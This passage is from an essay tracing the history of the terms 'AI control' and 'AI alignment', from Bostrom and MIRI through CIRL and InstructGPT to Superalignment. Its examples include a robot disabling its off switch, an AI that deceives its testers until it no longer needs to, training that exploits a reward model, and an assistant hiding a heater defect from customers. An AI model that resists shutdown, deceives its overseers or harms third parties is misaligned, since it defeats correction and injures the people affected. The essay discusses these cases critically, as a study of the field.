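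Paul Christiano, a researcher who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, gave more weight to gradual failures. In an interview with Filan (2021), he described people handing over more and more of the world's work to many AI systems, and how this can go badly wrong without any single machine being the enemy. Part of his account, as *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* explains, is that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. For example, a city that tells its systems to reduce reported crime may end up with fewer reports and just as much crime, and it may be unable to identify a particular day when it lost control.

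Hanson replied with the economics that Bostrom had started from. Agency rents are the extra benefits that agents can take because their principals cannot fully supervise them, such as a manager's office that is more expensive than the job requires. Hanson argued that Christiano's scenario was essentially an agency problem with extremely high rents, and that research on real principals and agents gave strong evidence against rents on that scale. This research is useful evidence about AI agents that resemble employees, but weaker evidence about agents much more capable than their employers, because the economists had no such agents to study.

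### What the controllers owe the machine

By 2014, some people already associated "AGI control" with slavery, and comparing it to employment instead does not remove the difficulty. In economists' models, an employer has to offer enough to make a job worth taking because an employee can refuse it. But an AI's makers choose what it wants. They could design it to want only their approval, and those models would then give them no reason to ask whether they had treated it fairly.

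Bostrom is also concerned about harm to digital minds. Just before the chapter on control, he describes "mind crime", in which a superintelligence might create trillions of conscious simulations of people to study human psychology, experiment on them and destroy them when they are no longer useful. He thinks this could be morally equivalent to genocide, with far more victims than any genocide in history. He also asks why Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, does not cover animals or digital minds.

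However, these victims live inside the machine and are not the machine itself. A superintelligence that its makers lock in a box, test with false temptations and shut down might have moral standing too. The term "the control problem" emphasizes the makers' safety and omits the interests of whatever they control. Someone could accept that every restraint Bostrom suggests is necessary and still want a name that allowed for the possibility that the machine has moral standing.

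### Christiano and Russell without the box

In the years after the book, some researchers kept the word "control" but applied it almost entirely to the machine's motives. Christiano, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, offered "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. In *The steering problem* he complained that most work on AI safety moved too quickly from a vague question, such as how to make an AI do good things, to a very narrow one. He wanted a precise version of "the big-picture problem of AI control" and proposed one that confining the AI would not solve. He asked whether programmers with access to human-level cognitive abilities could turn them into something as useful as a well-motivated human.

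Christiano was still using the term "AI control" in November 2016. Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, conceded that solving AI control would only delay the need for the world to coordinate on dangerous technology, though he thought it worth doing anyway. Five days later, Christiano (2016), in *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, ordered the three terms from broadest to narrowest, as he saw them at that time. "Safety" came first, followed by "control", which meant making sure that an AI doesn't competently pursue the wrong thing, and then "alignment", which meant understanding how to build systems that share human values.

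Christiano changed his mind in 2017, after an email discussion with people at MIRI, which had disliked "control" since 2014. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to the word and suggested "AI alignment" for the problem Bostrom described between a project and the machine it builds. Christiano adopted the suggestion, and by 2018 his blog was called *AI Alignment*. He later explained that the terms differ slightly. The control problem is how to cope with the possibility that an AI will have different preferences from its operator, and a very secure box could be part of the solution. Alignment means avoiding that difference in the first place, which a box does not do.

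Russell moved in the other direction. He too had disliked the term in 2014, when he wanted researchers to pursue intelligence provably aligned with human values rather than pure intelligence. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), he compared this with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as an intrinsic part of the work. He meant that AI researchers should treat good values as part of their job, not that they should physically contain the machine. But in 2019 he used the word "control" in the subtitle of his book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

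Russell thought the problem came from how his field defined success. In an essay for OpenMind, he observed that AI researchers study how machines achieve objectives but say little about which objectives to give them. He found the same gap in economics, statistics and operations research, which also take the objective as given. A very capable machine might therefore do exactly what its owner asked and still harm him, as King Midas was harmed when his wish was granted.

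*Human Compatible* proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain about what they are. It would have to learn about them from what people do, including their attempts to switch it off. Suppose a household robot estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth minus 10. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the plan is worth 2 points on average. If it leaves the switch alone, and she stops the plan only when it is bad, the average rises to 6. The robot therefore serves her better by letting her stop it. If it were certain that the plan was worth 10 points, it would expect no benefit from keeping the switch working.

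This resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal that an AI should treat its goals as estimates that programmers can correct. In Bostrom's terms, it is motivation selection, and it doesn't depend on confining the robot. The owner stays in control because the robot has a reason to let her. But that reason depends on her judgment, and if she would often stop good plans by mistake, the robot might serve her better by ignoring her. The reason also weakens as the robot learns more about her and becomes less uncertain. And a robot that serves several people still has to decide what to do when one of them tries to switch it off and another objects.

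### From the control problem to loss of control

In April 2020 Wikipedia's editors replaced the heading "motivation control" with "alignment", as many researchers had already done. Bostrom considered this the more important half of the control problem. Now that it had its own name, "control" could refer to the other half. CeSIA, the French centre for AI safety, explains that "AI control" in a newer research sense means managing and restraining a system that may act against human interests, whether or not anyone has succeeded in aligning it. The phrase may therefore refer to nearly opposite approaches in a paper from 2016 and one from 2024.

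Policy makers more often use "control" in the phrase "loss of control", which refers to an event, whereas Bostrom used the word for a technical problem. The phrase suits officials, who are used to planning for accidents and emergencies and can do so without a theory of machine motivation. It also covers a wider range of failures than the fable of the owl, including a single system escaping from a laboratory and a government handing over so many decisions that it can no longer take them back. But it implies that somebody had control to begin with, and leaves open who that was and whether they should have had it.

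## From value alignment to AI alignment, 2002 to 2018

Christiano took the word "alignment" from MIRI, and MIRI probably took it from Russell, but two other researchers had put it in a title twelve years earlier. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) started from the same principal–agent problem that Bostrom later borrowed. Their principal was a user, and their agent was a piece of technology that could sense and do only a few things. They were interested in the fact that the two may not represent the problem in the same terms. A thermostat registers temperature, for example, while its owner thinks about comfort and the heating bill. Shapiro and Schachter identified conditions that are necessary for the user to trust the agent, though they did not claim that these were sufficient, and proved that it is always possible to create them.

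They wrote for AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* symposium, where other papers dealt with a car that adapts to its driver and with safe learning in monkeys. These topics were far from superintelligence, but the problem they studied already contained a difficulty that every later version of "alignment" inherited. Suppose a company sells electric heaters and uses an AI assistant to answer its customers. The sales manager learns that the plug on one model can overheat and orders the assistant to conceal this, and it obeys. If the manager is the principal, the assistant is serving his aims, as a trustworthy agent should, but the customers are not a party to that arrangement.

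Few people noticed the paper. Years later, a forum user tracing the term's history found only 18 citations to it and could not tell whether Russell had read it.

### Russell's essay and MIRI's drafts

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, used the phrase "value alignment problem" in a contribution to Edge.org on 14 November 2014. He argued that the main danger was machines becoming very good at making decisions, rather than becoming conscious or malicious. A machine chooses actions using a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes that a human designer presumably specifies. If the designer leaves out something people care about, the machine will often push it to an extreme to get a better score. For example, a program that schedules deliveries by speed and fuel alone could work the drivers to exhaustion. FHI, Bostrom's institute, reproduced this argument on its website to describe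 its own position.

Russell's standard in the essay was "the values of the human race". The heater assistant fails it because its customers also belong to the human race. Russell also thought researchers would have to solve the problem for relatively unintelligent machines, which made it a practical matter for people who did not believe in superintelligence.

One LessWrong reader argued that a firm making money from self-modifying trading programs would want proof that the modified versions would still try to make a profit. Such a firm would care little about an institute for the friendliness of AI, the reader said, but might well pay one that could keep a program's goals fixed. The reader called this "just a branding suggestion". Another reader objected that people's values are not provably aligned with one another, so no machine could be aligned with all of them. A third replied that a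 machine could still do reasonably well by everyone unless their values conflicted dramatically.

MIRI was changing its vocabulary at the same time. According to Rob Bensinger, drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI announced the finished document on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, as the document was titled, called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

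### Who coined the name

Bensinger recalled that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before either used it publicly, when both were looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI". But another forum user asked Russell about it at an event and reported that he denied coining the name. Bensinger based his fuller account partly on a brief talk with Yudkowsky and told readers to take it with a grain of salt. He had shown it to Nate Soares, who co-wrote the agenda. Soares skimmed it and said it didn't quite match his recollections but was maybe "better than nothing".

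These statements conflict less than they seem to. Russell could have recommended a word he had picked up elsewhere. "Aligned" is also an ordinary word, and MIRI's drafts had described AI as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the change. Soares's doubts are harder to assess, because he did not say which parts of a long account he disagreed with.

The dates are consistent with Bensinger's version but don't prove it, since MIRI could have switched before Russell's essay appeared. Nobody in the dispute claims to have invented the phrase "value alignment". It seems safe to credit Shapiro and Schachter with the earliest known paper on it and Russell with making the phrase public in 2014. He probably also passed it on to MIRI.

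### Why MIRI dropped "value"

Bensinger gave two reasons for the shorter name. Value learning, or getting a machine to find out what people value, was only one of MIRI's topics, and MIRI did not want people to mistake it for the whole problem. Value learning takes up about one page of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, which gives more space to how a very reliable machine should make decisions and how it could reason about a successor so intelligent that the machine can't predict its exact choices.

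His other reason was that "value alignment" can suggest that people and machines each have values and that the two sides should be brought together, so a compromise between them might count as success. In addition, Yudkowsky had used "values" specifically to mean what humanity truly prefers.

Yudkowsky also thought "alignment" was better than the rival names. To him, "the control problem" sounded like wrestling with a rocket that was already pointing in a bad direction. "AI safety" made good behaviour sound like an extra, whereas engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up.

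Russell and MIRI took some time to discover that they meant different things. By Bensinger's account, Russell wanted machines to have good goals and to defer to humans, while MIRI wanted good outcomes from powerful AI by any technical means that worked, including confining a machine or limiting its abilities. Engineers who require somebody to check the heater assistant's messages before it can send them may contribute to a solution in MIRI's sense, even though this doesn't improve the assistant's goals.

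MIRI's second agenda, by Taylor et al. (2016), kept both value specification (giving the machine the right objective) and error tolerance (designing it to avoid large side effects even if the objective is somewhat wrong). But by then MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators". The sales manager is an operator but his customers are not, so their injuries now matter only so far as they affect him. Hiding the defect might still be against his interests if it leads to a lawsuit.

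### Value alignment as a game

Russell kept the word "value", and he and his colleagues at Berkeley gave the problem a mathematical form. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) started from inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique in which a machine watches someone act, assumes that she is acting efficiently, and infers her goal. They thought this was wrong for value alignment in two ways. First, a robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Second, she won't teach the robot much by making coffee as efficiently as she can while it watches. She would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot would do better to ask about any buttons it doesn't recognise.

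They therefore defined a game with two players, a human H and a robot R.

1. Chance picks a starting state of the world, *s*, and a parameter, θ, which represents what the human wants. Both players know in advance how likely each possibility is.
2. The human learns θ, but the robot does not.
3. Both see the current state and choose an action, and each sees what the other has done.
4. Both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and what the human wants. The world then moves to a new state and they choose again.

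Each player tries to maximise the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The robot gains only when the human does, so it has a reason to find out what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it. The researchers therefore did not have to add teaching or learning to the rules.

They illustrated this with an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items in total, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Considering only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on her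 own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Because she may choose items in order to teach the robot, it will misread her choice if it assumes she is only maximizing the value of her own turn.

The researchers also tested this on a simulated robot that had to learn which parts of a grid its user preferred. They compared two ways of demonstrating across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The "expert" demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The "instructive" demonstrator also visited other good spots, and the robot did better on every measure. Both demonstrators were computer programs, so the experiment supports the mathematics but does not show whether real people would teach this way.

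Finding the best strategies for two players with private information is usually extremely hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) made the calculation much faster and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

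### What the game leaves out

The economists' agents have desires of their own, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues held that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the machine's lack of information, because if people could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in. Their robot is designed from the start to maximize the human's reward, so it can never make Bostrom's treacherous turn. Nobody in the game has a reason to limit the robot's abilities, since a more capable robot is more useful. MIRI's boxes and error-tolerant designs are for the case that the game excludes, in which the machine has the wrong goal and is capable enough to act on it.

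*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises a different difficulty. The designers no longer have to specify what the user wants, but they do have to specify how likely each possible want is before the robot has learned anything. If they assign zero probability to her caring about something, watching her can't teach the robot that she does. The game also assumes that she knows her own reward function exactly, in which case she could just tell the robot what it is. Russell was aware that real people don't fit this assumption. In slides for a talk on value alignment, he described them as "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed" and noted that values differ between individuals and cultures.

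The game also has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought it would be interesting to extend it to a robot serving several people with competing objectives, but did not do so. If the sales manager is H and cares about sales but not about burns, the best robot will hide the faulty plug. Its uncertainty may lead it to check the order with him, but once he confirms it, the robot has no reason to hesitate. The game treats the customers as part of the state of the world, like the weather. The mathematics would work just as well with a customer as H, but it gives the company no reason to choose one.

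The word "value" nevertheless led some readers to expect machines with a built-in moral code. According to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field believed in a single universal set of human values to put into a machine, and that trying to give AI "values" and "ethics" would be dangerous folly. The Future of Life Institute, which credits Russell with helping to pioneer value alignment, was less careful. Its value alignment principle requires that the "goals and behaviors" of highly autonomous AI systems align with "human values", but doesn't specify whose.

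### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano used MIRI's shorter name but gave it a narrower meaning. In April 2018 he wrote that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared such an AI to a human assistant who is doing his best. An assistant who buys apples because he thinks H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. He may also misunderstand an instruction or miss a harmful side effect, and learning more would make him better at his job without making him more aligned. Christiano later called this "intent alignment", including in a 2021 interview with Filan.

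By this definition, the heater assistant is aligned with the manager if it hides the defect because he wants it to. It is still aligned if it reveals the defect by mistake. If it defies him and warns the customers, it is misaligned, although most people would think more highly of it for doing so. And if it hides the defect because it hopes he will end up in court, it is misaligned even though the customers hear the same words as in the first case.

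Christiano admitted that his definition was extremely imprecise. It is unclear what a machine is "trying" to do, and he warned against assuming that it tries to do whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people do not generally try to have as many children as possible. He thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more difficult, and that working out its meaning was part of the alignment problem.

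Rohin Shah, first author of the 2025 Google DeepMind paper on technical AGI safety, explained why such a loose definition might still be useful. Many researchers had started by defining ideal behaviour and then tried to build a machine to carry it out as well as possible. But a powerful machine might turn a small error in the definition into a disaster. Christiano's approach was to get the machine's motivation right and then make it competent. Shah thought this more achievable, because people sometimes sincerely try to help one another, but nobody can work out the perfect behaviour for achieving another person's goals. He also thought a well-meaning but incompetent machine was much less likely to cause human extinction, though he did not rule it out.

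A critic replied that this division made some urgent problems look like mere matters of competence. For example, a machine trying to help someone might give them a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument, and so corrupt the values it is supposed to serve. Christiano agreed that a definition should not settle which research matters most, and said he shouldn't have justified his own by calling the excluded problems less urgent.

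Another critic asked about a machine that watches its user and draws completely the wrong conclusion about her goals. It might be "trying" to do what she wants and be mistaken, or it might be pursuing something else. Christiano's definition treats these cases very differently, but it may be impossible to tell from the algorithm which one applies. This objection is more serious than the first because changing the order of priorities doesn't answer it.

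The first critic also thought MIRI had the better claim to the word "alignment", because it had used the word earlier and more broadly. Yudkowsky defined the field as the study of how to develop advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano thought this definition would include nearly any work that helped, from AI ethics to making machines more capable. He argued that MIRI's 2014 sentence about reliably pursuing beneficial goals was very close to his own definition, since doing what the user wants is one beneficial goal. That is true when the user wants coffee but not in the case of the sales manager, where the two definitions differ.

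### How the name spread in 2018

Shah started the AI Alignment Newsletter the same month Christiano published his definition, and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, followed in July. The Forum later republished the definition, and readers there argued about whether it was too narrow. In November, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* defined the "agent alignment problem" as creating agents that act in accordance with the user's intentions. This definition is close to Christiano's but also requires the agent to succeed, because an agent that means well and fails does not behave as its user intended.

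The term "AI alignment" caught on before people agreed on what it meant. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018), a survey dated 11 December 2018, found no single accepted definition, though Christiano's had gained "a decent amount of traction". Carroll nevertheless argued that all the approaches he surveyed could be described as versions of the Berkeley game. Researchers who defined alignment differently could still use similar mathematics, as long as the machine served only one person.

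### Three meanings, or two new words

Bensinger later proposed that everyone admit that "the alignment problem" could mean any of three overlapping projects. The first was intent alignment. The second was getting an AI to safely carry out a few very difficult, concrete tasks to end the period of acute existential risk. MIRI's test case for the second was to have an AI produce two strawberries identical at the cellular level without doing anything weird or disruptive. The third was to have AI work out how to make the future good, as in coherent extrapolated volition.

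The heater assistant passes the first test if its motive is to please the manager. It could also pass something like the strawberry test if it hid the defect and did nothing more drastic, such as breaking into a regulator's files. It would almost certainly fail the third test, because hardly anyone would want the company to hide the plug's defect from them.

Bensinger saw some merit in using "alignment" only for getting AI to do what a particular person wants, because this makes it obvious that someone could use the same techniques for bad ends. But he said Yudkowsky would object to the message this would send to idealistic young researchers, who might conclude that serious people only try to make AI useful to the powerful. One forum user had a similar worry about the strawberry project, and thought an AI that could end a period of danger by itself was really a superintelligent weapon. Bensinger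 answered that the plans he usually had in mind did not involve physical force against anyone.

In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, Roko wanted to replace "alignment" with two terms. "Aimability" would mean making AI do what its creator, owner or user intends, whether good or bad. "Goalcraft" would mean choosing the goals that lead to the best outcomes, which Yudkowsky had called Friendliness content. Roko compared "alignment" to a discipline that combines designing car engines with writing navigation software because both help to make a good car. Respondents to Roko's Twitter polls divided fairly evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant. Such polls are weak evidence of how researchers use the word, but Carroll's survey had found no agreement either.

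Roko was mainly worried that the choice of goals would be neglected. Researchers can make measurable progress on aimability and publish it, while the choice of goals has no name of its own and may be left to extremists or unscrupulous companies. In the heater company example, the engineers who built the assistant did their job perfectly, and under Roko's scheme objecting to the order would be someone else's job.

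A commenter suggested "technical" and "game-theoretic" alignment instead, arguing that people have competing visions of how to organise society and that AI regulation won't settle them. They trusted market competition to guard against extremist goals, and warned that arguing directly over which goals are best would invite manipulation and bad faith. The reply was that AI might make possible much better ways of combining people's preferences, which was the purpose of extrapolated volition.

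Competition might help the heater's customers, but only if a rival firm found out about the plug and told them. Roko's two subjects are also hard to keep apart. To do what the manager intends, the assistant has to judge whether "don't mention the plug" still applies when a customer writes that hers is smoking. It can't judge that without some view of what he cares about, and he may never have thought about it.

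## Alignment after language models, 2019 to 2026

In 2018 researchers were still debating "alignment" as a problem for machines that nobody could yet build. A popular book then applied the word to software that courts and employers were already using. By 2022 "alignment" was also the name of a process that OpenAI applied to its products before selling them.

### A book that joined two subjects

In 2016, Brian Christian, a writer who had studied computer science and philosophy, began working full-time on *The Alignment Problem* (2020). He recalled in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, that Bostrom had by then warned about long-term risk and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* had raised concerns about the ethics of machine learning. Christian suspected that the two camps were working on the same project of making machine-learning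 systems do what people want. In his view, this covered both a six-parameter formula that recommends prisoners for parole and a language model with 100 billion parameters.

*Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (Polhemus, 2020) reports that Christian conducted about one hundred interviews for the book. About half the people he tried the idea on disagreed with it. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was an early supporter and told him that the problems were closely related even at a technical level. By 2021 Christian had the impression that more people had come round to the idea than had abandoned it.

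The book uses the same name for the risk of extinction, for résumé filters with a gender bias, and for bail and parole tools that seem to treat Black and white defendants differently. As with the biased hiring program, the name is a better fit for a tool that doesn't do what its designers intended than for one that does exactly what a harsh parole board wants.

### Why GPT-3 needed coaxing

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in text from the internet. The model could translate, but a user had to know how to ask. David Krueger, a professor who had worked on existential risk from AI for years, gives an example in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026). To get the French for "apple", a user could type a list pairing "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", then add "apple" and an arrow. GPT-3 would probably continue with "pomme".

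Plain instructions worked less well with GPT-3. When OpenAI's researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, the model produced three more requests for stories. Those requests might reasonably come next on a web page of writing exercises, but they weren't the story the researchers had asked for.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called language models trained to predict the next word "misaligned", because that objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Although Christiano was a coauthor, the paper followed the 2018 work on reward modeling and judged alignment by whether the model acted as its user intended, not by what it was trying to do.

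### Training on human preferences

They called the retrained models InstructGPT and produced them in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer.
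3. The researchers then trained the language model by trial and error, on 31,000 prompts, to write answers that the reward model scored highly. They deducted points if it strayed too far from the model made in the first step, because it might otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. If a contractor preferred answer A to answer B, training raised the predicted probability of that preference, 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)). A lead of 1 point for A corresponds to a probability of 73 percent, and a lead of 3 points to 95 percent. The score is therefore a prediction about the contractors' preferences, and a false answer can score well if it would have convinced them.

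In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. Careful prompting closed only part of the gap. The figure was still 71 percent when GPT-3 was given an opening text chosen from a competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour trying to write the best one.

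InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21 percent of the time, against 41) in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only information from the source. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but no fewer without that request. When asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

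These results make sense for a model trained to do as it is told. Ouyang and colleagues said that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause real-world harm. They had told the contractors to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those two were what they really cared about. If the heater company's sales manager had told InstructGPT not to mention the faulty plug, it would probably have obeyed.

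### Whom they were aligning to

Ouyang and colleagues claimed to have aligned the model with the preferences of their contractors, not with human values. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The researchers' preferences also mattered, because the researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers had an influence too, since they supplied most of the training prompts. For most of the project, these customers came off a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees.

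These groups may want different things. A customer may want a model that keeps people on its website as long as possible, which those people may not want. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of the groups was the right one to align a model with, and they thought it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences at once.

The InstructGPT paper tested whether its results depended on the particular contractors who produced the training data. A second group, who had produced none of that data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But they came from the same agencies and did the same kind of paid work, so their preferences are weak evidence of what a patient or a prisoner would prefer.

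### A step in making a product

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default language model in its API. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product. It also suggested that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of the original training, too little to teach the model much that was new.

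The low cost helps to explain why the word spread in industry. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for its customers' tasks, OpenAI would benefit more from spending money on aligning existing models than on training larger ones. They also worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on other tasks caused by aligning a model. They wanted the tax to be low because developers might otherwise choose more capable unaligned models. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in.

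"Alignment" could now mean a stage in producing a model, between its first training and its release. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, complained of "something of a terminological confusion" between alignment in this everyday sense and safety. They argued that people really need a guarantee of safety, and that alignment is one set of techniques for obtaining it, but not the best. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger quotes a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". As recently as 2021, Krueger had written in his doctoral thesis that "alignment" was the more specific term for work on existential risk.

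### Whether it was only product development

*The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023) makes the commercial objection at length, arguing that alignment work often turns into "product development in disguise" and that focus groups were the original form of learning from human feedback. The essay compares OpenAI's ChatGPT with Anthropic's Claude. Both companies trained a preference model on comparisons between pairs of answers, choosing the more helpful, honest and harmless one. People made the choices for ChatGPT, while another AI following written principles made them for Claude. In both cases, "aligned" meant that the chatbot's answers did well in these comparisons. Anthropic also used the three qualities to advertise Claude.

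The essayist also complains that such training makes a chatbot sound good, which is easier than making it good. Under some of Claude's principles, the better answer was the one that "implies" that the system wants only the good of humanity. The essayist asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. ChatGPT called her Mei Ling, Claude called her Mei Chen, and both made her shy, studious and burdened by her parents' expectations. One prompt can't show how common such stereotypes were, but it does show that polite answers can still contain them.

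The InstructGPT study gives this critique some support. Its training prompts came largely from customers, and contractors checked, among other things, whether an answer would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that companies commonly train models on human data to suit a particular use, but they thought their own work differed because it aimed to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems. That aim doesn't show whether the method will prevent a catastrophe.

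The fact that companies profit from alignment research doesn't show that it won't make AI safer, since companies also make money from brakes. Ouyang and colleagues argued that working on real products quickly showed them which techniques worked, whereas most earlier alignment research had been theoretical or had used small artificial problems. They also pointed out that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems included learning from human feedback, but conceded that they were not directly addressing the problems that arise only with such systems. The essayist accepted that the methods might help with some concrete harms, and was mainly suspicious that the leading research directions suited the companies so well.

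Krueger, who is not enthusiastic about the companies' methods, gives the best argument for the practical usage. In *Diary of a Doomer* he recalls having the same conversation about half a dozen times at every AI conference, with students who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors called it a waste of time. Language models changed the professors' minds after intellectual curiosity and fear of extinction had failed to, because researchers could see that getting a model to use its abilities was a problem in itself. Within a few years the usual attitude was that alignment was obviously a problem but not an existential risk.

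From 2021 some established researchers began to tell Krueger that they feared extinction after all. He attributes their alarm to how well the models worked. The word "alignment" had brought them to the subject, but they might have been just as alarmed if OpenAI had called its method "instruction training". Krueger also sees a drawback in the new interest, because the methods could make AI very useful without making it safe, a position he calls a "ditch of danger".

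### Superalignment, 2023 to 2024

One writer who preferred "alignment" to "safety" complained in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* that "alignment" was sliding backwards "on the semantic treadmill", and expected to need a new word soon. In July 2023, OpenAI introduced the term "superalignment". *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on steering and controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had helped to lead the InstructGPT project, led the team. OpenAI promised them 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

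In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence by the middle of 2027. Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined the new Superalignment team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). So the people who had made "alignment" a practical term now needed the prefix "super" to talk about superintelligence, which MIRI had not needed in 2014 because its alignment agenda was about superintelligence.

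The prefix showed that OpenAI did not think its chatbot training had solved the problem. It also made the remaining problem sound like a larger version of the one OpenAI had already made progress on. Krueger doubts this. He expects companies to have AI systems build smarter ones, which will build smarter ones still. He thinks the result might work so differently from today's models that it needs entirely different techniques.

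OpenAI closed the team in 2024, about three years before the deadline. The team never received the promised computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in the headline of a report by Kahn that year (listed under gwern.net's *‘AI safety’ tag*).

### Krueger's case against "aligned"

Krueger argues that the word "alignment" now makes the situation look better than it is. His first reason is that people confuse an AI being aligned with anyone being able to tell that it is. He calls telling whether an AI is aligned "the assurance problem" and thinks it may be much harder than aligning one. Developers train a model by rewarding and correcting its behaviour, not by writing goals into it, so they can't be sure what goals it has learned. Krueger says that when a company calls a model aligned, it means that the company's own researchers think it is.

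Ouyang and colleagues had already met this difficulty in the InstructGPT study. They wanted the model to be honest, which depends on whether its statements match its beliefs, but they could not determine its beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. This was a sensible substitute for a model like InstructGPT, which made up expert theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, but it would work poorly for the machine Bostrom feared, because that machine would tell the truth in every test until it no longer needed to.

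Krueger also objects to talk of "solving" alignment, as if a model were either aligned or not. All existing models misbehave sometimes, so we should ask how aligned is aligned enough, and he says nobody knows. The answer presumably depends on the job. A translation program that does what its user intends 99 percent of the time is good. An AI agent that runs a company without supervision, and whose values differ slightly from its owner's, may do something the owner cannot undo. Researchers who call a model "pretty aligned" are usually thinking of something like the translation program, but Krueger expects systems to become more like the agent.

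Even perfect alignment might not prevent disaster. Companies could align their AI systems with profit, or a small group could use obedient ones to seize power. Krueger thinks people assume such problems away when they equate solving alignment with preventing disaster. Not everyone who uses the word makes this mistake. A commenter discussing *Safety isn't safety without a social model* accepted that an AI that does what its user wants could destroy the world, but would describe this as "we successfully aligned AI and things went wrong anyway". *Don't call it AI alignment* argued instead for dropping the term, on the grounds that what matters is that people keep control of their future, and that aligning AI with any particular values is relatively unimportant to that.

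Krueger is persuasive about what the word can hide, but he doesn't count how often developers misuse it, and some have been careful. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its InstructGPT models were "far from fully aligned or fully safe", treating alignment as a matter of degree and as separate from safety. The broad usage can also make chatbots look worse than they are. If a clumsy summary counts as misalignment, so does nearly every other fault in a chatbot, and a reader may take a list of such faults as evidence of hostile intentions.

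### When one kind of alignment hinders another

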